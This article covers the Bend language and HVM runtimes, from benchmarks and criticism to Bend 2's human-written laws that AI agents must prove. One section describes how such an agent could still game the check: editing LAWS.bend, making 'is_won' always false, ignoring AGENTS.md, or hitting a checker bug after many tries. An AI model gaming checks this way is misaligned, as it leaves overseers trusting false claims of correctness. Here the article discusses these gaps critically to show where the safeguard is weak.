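This adds the numbers from 0 to 2²⁸ − 1. The two calls to total are independent, so HVM2 can run them at the same time. Each makes two more, and 14 levels down there are 16,384 calls, about as many as the GPU threads in Bend's published tests. The README's own example is a bitonic sort, which sorts the two halves of a tree in opposite directions and then merges them. It has the same divide-and-conquer shape. The developers published these times:

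| Program | M3 Max, one thread | M3 Max, many threads | RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (guide) | 147 s | 8.49 s | 0.82 s |
| Bitonic sort (README) | 12.15 s | 0.96 s | 0.21 s |

The one-thread times come from a reference interpreter that the guide calls slow, and the others from different interpreters written in C and CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs. For the sum, the run in the second column is 17 times faster than the run in the first, on a chip that the developers ran with 16 threads in the sort test. Perfect scaling across 16 threads would make it only 16 times faster, so part of the gain must come from the better interpreter.

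### Launch and reception

Taelin announced Bend on Twitter in May 2024, writing that after almost ten years of work he had "finally realized a dream: running a high-level language on GPUs". The Future of Coding newsletter reproduced the announcement.

HOC had planned a quiet release and then slow growth once Bend had a standard library. The team joked that the post would barely reach 100 likes. Taelin says it got 13,000, and that Bend was featured in videos on major YouTube channels and received more than 25,000 GitHub stars. The star count may include HOC's other projects, since HigherOrderCO's Bend repository had only 19,136 in January 2026. He was encouraged, but worried about so many people discovering the language before it was ready.

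Some of the coverage described features Bend didn't have. Slashdot's *Mojo, Bend, and the Rise of AI-First Programming Languages* relayed a VentureBeat article that credited Bend with automatic differentiation, which computes the gradients used to train neural networks, and with "seamless integration" with AI frameworks. Neither the README nor the guide mentions either feature. According to the early guide, Bend could not yet print text or read a file, so the guide's "Hello, world!" program returns the words as its result. One Slashdot reader explained that the language wasn't designed exclusively for AI, and another advised treating any new language as a toy until employers ask for it.

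### Slow cores and generous baselines

Bend's developers conceded the most damaging criticism themselves, calling its single-core performance "extremely sub-par" in the README. Taelin writes in the HVM2 paper that HVM2 on one core is about five times slower than GHC, or up to 100 times slower on programs that GHC can run with loops and mutable arrays. He adds that a C program adding up a few billion numbers on one core will easily beat HVM2 on thousands of threads. The showcase program in Bend's guide does almost exactly this job. Taelin explains that C keeps a running total, while HVM2 builds a tree of unfinished calls in memory.

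The developers replied that they had put their effort into the parallel evaluator and had barely started on the compiler. They promised substantial improvements with every release, and Taelin said loops, arrays and native constructors would be easy to add.

A sceptical poster in the Julia programming language's forum thread *Bend* listed earlier projects that had tried to parallelise programs automatically, and argued that developers had dropped them because the results weren't fast. According to the poster, the parallelism that survived was the kind programmers switch on themselves, because automatic systems couldn't guarantee that they wouldn't slow ordinary code down. "It currently doesn't speed up code," the poster wrote of Bend. The poster also objected to calling Bend programs "regular code", because they can't change a variable or use a normal loop. The guide also describes immutable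 variables as annoying, and says the developers have ideas for making Bend more like Python.

A commenter on LWN argued that most programs spend their time waiting for memory, and that GPU memory is fast only when neighbouring threads read neighbouring addresses. The commenter saw no reason to expect this from interaction nets, whose nodes can end up anywhere in memory. A better compiler might not fix this problem. LWN's own test was more encouraging, though it again compared Bend only with itself. Bend took 68 seconds on one thread, 25 on four and 0.78 on a GPU.

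*Bend vs Reality*, by EduardoRFS, examines the choice of baseline by translating the bitonic sort into OCaml, a functional language that lets programmers start parallel tasks by hand. Taelin had reported that Bend took 0.58 seconds on the RTX 4090. On an M3 Max, a literal OCaml translation took 2.89 seconds without parallelism and 1.18 seconds with it, and a more natural parallel version took 0.86 seconds. The large graphics card was thus only about 1.5 times faster than the laptop chip running the last version, though EduardoRFS estimated that the card drew at least 100 times as much power as a single core of that chip. Adding the parallel branches to the literal version took less than 20 minutes. EduardoRFS had no RTX 4090 and relied on Taelin's number, and acknowledged that later versions of Bend would do better.

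Taelin had faced a similar complaint about HVM1, whose charts compared several HVM threads with one GHC thread. He replied in the README that the charts also included HVM on one thread, and that GHC can't use more threads unless somebody changes the code. He wrote that the charts were meant to show how HVM scales, not to claim that it was faster than GHC. Bend's guide likewise says that readers would "absolutely **not** want to sort numbers like that" and that the real targets are programs such as compilers and proof checkers, which are hard to write for GPUs by hand. This is a fair defence of the benchmark as a test of scaling, but it doesn't answer EduardoRFS's point that somebody who wants a fast program can get most of the benefit with 20 minutes' work in an existing language. To answer that, HOC needed to show one of those harder programs running faster on Bend than elsewhere, and its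 launch documents contain no such result.

### Small numbers and no types

Bend's numbers have 24 bits, so its whole numbers wrap around to zero after 16,777,215. The guide's sum, which took 147 seconds on one core, should come to about 3.6 × 10¹⁶. The exact total is a multiple of 2²⁴, so the correct output in Bend is 0.

The developers admitted that the number types were "quite small" and promised larger ones soon. The limit comes from the design that makes HVM2 safe. Each end of a wire has 32 bits. Three of them give the kind of node and five give the kind of number, which leaves 24 for the number itself. A node then fits into 64 bits, which a GPU can swap in one uninterruptible operation. Taelin planned to double both sizes, which would also lift a 4 GB memory limit, but noted that GPUs can't swap 128 bits this way.

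Bend also had no type checker. The documentation for *bend-lang 0.2.33* warns that "the compiler will not stop you from using values incorrectly". Its example is a program that should add up a list and return 6, but compares two lists with an operator that works only on numbers. Bend compiles the program without an error, and the program returns a meaningless function. Mixing whole numbers with decimals is just as risky, because HVM2 misreads the bits of one of them and this version had no way to convert between the two.

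The developers documented these traps and advised users to run Bend's "check" command before trying a new program. These measures don't replace a type system, which HVM2 needs more than most runtimes do. Taelin writes in the HVM2 paper that any language compiling to it must have a type system or something similar to reject terms like two applied to itself. Bend automatically inserts duplicators whenever a program uses a variable twice, and the developers acknowledge in the documentation that duplicators depart from the normal rules of the λ-calculus. Taelin proposed a checker to identify safe programs and a slower evaluator for the rest, but left both for later.

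## From SupGen to Bend 2: Taelin's work since the 2024 launch

In April 2024, a month before Bend's launch, Taelin claimed that language models would never solve a puzzle he called A::B, and offered $10,000 for a prompt that proved him wrong. The puzzle is a row of tokens: A#, #A, B# and #B. When the # signs of two neighbours face each other, the pair vanishes if the letters match and swaps places if they differ, much like nodes in interaction combinators. So B# A# #B #A B# becomes B# #B A# #A B#, and then just B#. To win, a model using the prompt had to solve at least 90% of random 12-token rows. Within days, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved 47 out of 50 with a contestant's prompt. Taelin admitted he was wrong and paid the prize.

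### Searching for programs with superpositions

Taelin still kept looking for an alternative to language models. That summer, his *Accelerating Discrete Program Search with SUP Nodes* proposed generating code by brute force. The user gives a few examples of inputs and outputs, and the computer tries candidate programs until one fits. The number of candidates grows exponentially with their length, but they have a lot in common, so testing each one separately repeats many calculations. Taelin had planned to spread this work over Bend's many threads, but then realised he could avoid most of it by using superpositions, the nodes that hold two values at once.

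The README of HigherOrderCO's *HVM4*, the latest runtime in the series, gives a small example that adds 10 to the superposition {1, 2} and prints 11 and 12. When the addition meets the superposition, it splits into two additions, and a duplicator supplies the 10 to both. This example saves no work because HVM4 still does two additions, but if a long calculation replaced the 10, HVM4 would run it once and use the result twice.

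HVM can superpose functions as well as numbers, which makes the search possible. In Taelin's test, the computer had to find a function that reads a string of bits in pairs, turning 01 and 10 into 10, and 00 and 11 into 01. Candidates could write a 0, write a 1, branch on the next input bit, start again on the rest of the input, or return the rest unchanged. Taelin supplied two ten-bit examples. Both outputs start with 1, so any candidate that starts by writing a 0 is wrong. HVM holds all those candidates in one branch of a superposition and can drop the whole branch at the first bit, before working out how any of them continues.

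His Haskell version listed complete programs and tested them one at a time. It took about 2.8 seconds, while HVM took 0.0085 seconds, or about 330 times less. Taelin published the Haskell code and asked whether he was doing something wrong. One reader, LiamGoodacre, sped it up a little. Another, AHartNtkn, pointed to published work on nondeterministic search that would give Haskell much of what superpositions provide. The choice of baseline matters because a Haskell program that tested candidates while building them could also abandon everything that starts with the wrong bit.

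### SupGen on the Lean forum

SupGen, which Taelin demonstrated in a video in January 2025, applied the method to a language with dependent types, where searching for a program of a given type can also mean searching for a proof. SupGen fills any unknown part of a proof with a superposition of every possible term of the right type, and the type checker discards those that don't fit.

Jason Rute, who works on AI for theorem proving, brought the demo to the Lean community's forum. In *SupGen*, Rute (2025) expected such a tool to have limited use on its own because it could not pick relevant theorems from a library. Proving everything from the basic definitions can make proofs more than exponentially longer. Other symbolic provers have the same problem, and Rute said the usual solution was to add a machine-learning system to select relevant theorems.

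Taelin replied that SupGen could use a library by superposing all of it and trying everything in it, without an index to narrow the choice. He suspected that an index would only slow it down. Abdalrhman Mohamed, who works on a similar tool for Lean, had already warned in the thread that any automatic prover performs poorly if it has too many useless theorems to try. Superposition reduces the work of trying a useless theorem only if that attempt shares work with other attempts. Benchmarks would be needed to show whether the savings are enough for a library as large as Lean's, and Rute knew of no paper that had any. Rute wrote that "Victor is a good salesman" but that Twitter posts were hard to evaluate.

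Taelin answered that a paper would come but would take a while. He said SupGen was already considerably faster than the best tools that generate programs from examples, though he had compared it only with tools that don't use language models. He also expected it to greatly outperform Canonical, a similar prover by Chase Norman, but asked people not to quote him on that until the paper existed.

He acknowledged that SupGen could repeat a step only through folds, which process a piece of data from one end to the other. It found only linear programs, which use each value exactly once, so it couldn't find even a function that squares a number by multiplying it by itself. It also couldn't yet generate types, which serious theorem proving would require. He had put theorem proving aside to work on programs first, and said SupGen's ability to prove theorems at all was "almost by accident".

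By 1 February 2025, Taelin had announced that SupGen would not be open source. Alex Meiburg, another forum member, was sorry to hear this and assumed SupGen would be available only as an online service. The decision left Rute and Norman without an easy way to test SupGen against Canonical.

### What became of SupGen and the new runtimes

The search experiments required lazy evaluation, which HVM2 lacked, so Taelin ran them on a modified HVM1. HigherOrderCO began HVM3 in November 2024 to combine the strengths of HVM1 and HVM2, and intended it to become Bend's main runtime. It was still unfinished in March 2025. HVM4 came next. It is written in C and can compile programs to standalone C. In May 2026, its README still carried the warning "you're here before launch".

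The plan for the language changed more drastically. In June 2025, the README for HigherOrderCO's *Bend2* (2025) promised one final language that would combine all of Taelin's earlier work, run on GPUs, CPUs, the web and HVM, and check proofs. Language models would write much of the code, and a theorem prover called NeoGen would fix their mistakes.

The version of Bend 2 released in September 2026 doesn't run on HVM3 or HVM4, and its website doesn't mention SupGen or NeoGen. It depends on language models to write the proofs. Less than two years earlier, Taelin had told Rute that a version of SupGen able to learn would outperform these models.

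### Laws and proofs

Bend 2 is meant to make some of the instructions that programmers give their coding agents enforceable. Agents can now change hundreds of lines in minutes, faster than anybody can review them, so many programmers keep a file of instructions for them, usually called AGENTS.md. But PyTorchKR, the Korean PyTorch community, points out in its introduction to the language, *Bend 2* (2026), that nothing happens if an agent ignores an instruction.

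A project has a LAWS.bend file, where a human states what must always be true of the program, and a PROOF.bend file, where the AI proves each law. The command "bend PROOF.bend" fails if any law lacks a valid proof, and a team can set up its repository to reject changes that fail this check. The developers' suggested laws include that all balances must add up to zero, that a player can't walk through solid walls, and that a sorting function must always return numbers in ascending order. The first law is close to the theorem Taelin had wanted to use Formality to prove about Ethereum contracts.

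The official demonstration is a small game with one law: winning is impossible. The player wins by reaching a flag, but the flag is in a closed room in the top left corner. In ordinary notation, the law is:

for every list of moves m: is_won(replay(start, m)) = False

Testing can't establish this, because there are infinitely many lists of moves. A proof can work by induction, one move at a time. It needs to show that the player is always outside the room, which is a stronger claim than that the player never wins. The weaker claim isn't enough for the induction, because a player standing next to the flag hasn't won yet but could win on the next move. The player starts outside the room, and if no single move leads from outside to inside, the player stays outside however long the game goes on. Since the flag is inside, nobody ever wins.

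The user then asks the AI to make the board wrap around, so that a player who walks off one edge reappears at the opposite one. The room had walls on only two sides, with the edges of the board closing off the others. After the change, the player can walk up to the top right, step off the right edge and reappear inside the room. The claim about single moves is now false and the proof fails. In the demonstration, the AI tried again until it had closed the gap with more walls. PyTorchKR reproduces the final map, where F is the flag, P the player and # a wall:

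```
...#.......#
.F.#.......#
...#.......#
####.......#
............
........P...
............
####........
```

The new walls are on the far right and along the bottom left. The board wraps around, so they form the room's two missing sides even though they look detached from it. Without the wall on the right, the player could win in nine moves, four up and five to the right.

### What a law doesn't cover

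On Bend's website, the developers write that merging a bug is "mathematically impossible". At most, this is true of bugs that break a law, and a law can be wrong. PyTorchKR notes that a badly written law gives a weak guarantee. For example, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies the suggested law about sorting. A proper law would also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

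The game's law relies on the functions "replay", "start" and "is_won", which are all in the program that the AI is free to edit. An AI could satisfy the law by making "is_won" always return False, so that reaching the flag no longer counts as winning. PyTorchKR also lists moving the flag and making the room deadly as acceptable solutions. These may be fine in a demonstration, but a user who wanted the game to stay the same would have to add laws requiring that or read the code the laws depend on.

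The AI could also tamper with the laws. Bend 2 rejects a PROOF.bend that doesn't import the LAWS.bend next to it, so the AI can't simply leave the laws out, but the language doesn't stop it from editing LAWS.bend. The developers rely on the convention that this file belongs to humans, and on its being short enough that people will notice a change. The website's installation instructions are an even weaker safeguard, since they tell users to put the proof-checking command in AGENTS.md, where the agent can ignore it like any other instruction. The guarantee needs an automatic check that the agent can't switch off.

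Another drawback is that Bend 2 rejects a correct program if the AI hasn't found a proof for it. This should happen less often as models get better at proving things, which would make the language more practical.

### Speed without interaction combinators

An agent will check its proofs after every change only if checking is quick. The developers claim that Bend 2 takes a second at most, whereas Lean and Rocq can take minutes on a medium-sized project. Kind had also beaten Lean in benchmarks, and one of its developers attributed this to what Kind left out.

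The developers claim that Bend 2 programs run at nearly the speed of C on one core, and at up to a hundred times their single-core speed on sixteen cores or a GPU. The hundredfold gain must come from the GPU, since sixteen cores can't normally give more than sixteenfold. These figures come from an Apple M4 Max, and not every program reaches them. The project's benchmarks include a program that ran 5.3 times slower than C, and another that ran slower on the GPU than on sixteen cores. GPUs need a lot of similar work to do at once, so some programs will always suit them badly. Even the program that was 5.3 times slower than C compares well with Bend 1, whose runtime could be far slower than GHC on one core.

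Bend 2 got faster by dropping interaction combinators, the idea Taelin had started from. Programs written for Bend 1 don't work in it. According to PyTorchKR's account of the paper on BendRT, the new runtime, the project kept its goal but discarded the mechanism. In exchange for losing optimal sharing, Bend 2 runs sequential code at native speed, as ordinary machine instructions. It also stores data in flat blocks of memory, which addresses the LWN commenter's objection to interaction nets. Programmers can now tell from their code roughly how much time and memory it will use, which is hard when the runtime may merge calls that look separate.

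Bend 2 gives up the mechanism that let HVM1 fuse repeated negations and let Taelin's searcher discard whole families of programs at once. This loss affects few ordinary programs. Taelin's choice suggests that he came to agree with Asperti that functional programmers can mostly do without optimal sharing, at least for the programs Bend 2 is meant for.

Bend 2 keeps Bend 1's approach to parallelism, in which the programmer splits a job into independent calls. EduardoRFS's OCaml translation had shown that this approach doesn't need interaction combinators.

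### Can Bend 2 prove something false?

A law gives no protection if the checker accepts false proofs, as Kind's did because it allowed unrestricted recursion. The 2025 plan for Bend2 still listed unrestricted recursion as a feature, but the released language is stricter. Its developers describe its core, BendTT, as an affine dependent type theory, so it again restricts using a value more than once. Formality needed this restriction partly for Lamping's algorithm, whereas in Bend 2 it supports Taelin's argument that the language is consistent.

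A false statement corresponds to a type that has no values, so a program that claims to prove it can never finish. If every program finishes, there can be no such proof. Taelin's argument rests on these premises:

- **There are no loops.** A program can't simply repeat an instruction forever.
- **Recursion always shrinks.** A function may call itself only on a smaller piece of its input. A function that measures the list [5, 8, 9] calls itself on [8, 9], then [9], then the empty list, where it has to stop.
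- **Functions can't be copied.** Without this rule, a program could run forever with neither loops nor recursion. The rule excludes (λx.x x)(λx.x x), the endless loop that Formality's boxes also ruled out.

The last premise is the unusual one. Lean and Rocq let programs copy functions freely and prevent paradoxes with other restrictions in their type systems. Taelin's rule is also inconvenient if taken strictly, because the usual way to apply a function to every element of a list uses the function once per element and so has to copy it.

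Each premise rules out a known way for a program to run forever. A proof must also show that there are no other ways, even when several features of the language interact. The argument also assumes that a program keeps its type while it runs, since otherwise it could finish with a value of the wrong type. Gaps like these are easy to miss in an informal argument. Claude Fable, a language model from Anthropic, found a flaw in Taelin's, and he repaired it.

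Even a perfect theory doesn't protect users from mistakes in the software that implements it. Lean is much older than Bend 2 and has had far more scrutiny, but its kernel accepted a false proof in July 2026. Ramana Kumar, working with AI, had published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check some of the information in certain data type definitions. Lean's underlying theory was fine. The developers had a fix ready an hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug.

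The false disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker for Lean, because of a second, unrelated bug. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that the two bugs were discovered so close together because AI models were now good enough to find them.

That matters a great deal for Bend 2, where an AI writes the proofs and keeps trying until the checker accepts one. A human who makes a mistake in a proof is unlikely to hit on a checker bug that hides it, but an AI making thousands of attempts might, even by accident. The Bend 2 website has a promise of "bug-free" apps near the top and a warning at the bottom to expect bugs in Bend itself.

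### Who runs Bend now

PyTorchKR credits Bend to Taelin at Higher Order Company, but the new language has a website and GitHub account separate from the company's. The code is open source under the Apache 2.0 licence. The website lists no owner or source of funding.

In August 2026, HigherOrderCO still described itself on GitHub as a start-up that believed interaction nets would lead to massively parallel runtimes and processors, and it listed Bend 1 and HVM2 at the top of its page. A month later, Taelin dropped interaction nets with the release of Bend 2.

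The page gives a contact address but no information about staff or finances. In mid-2024, Taelin estimated that HOC could keep going for about two years, until mid-2026. If it was still operating when Bend 2 appeared, it must have found more money or cut its spending, but an old GitHub page is weak evidence that it was still operating.
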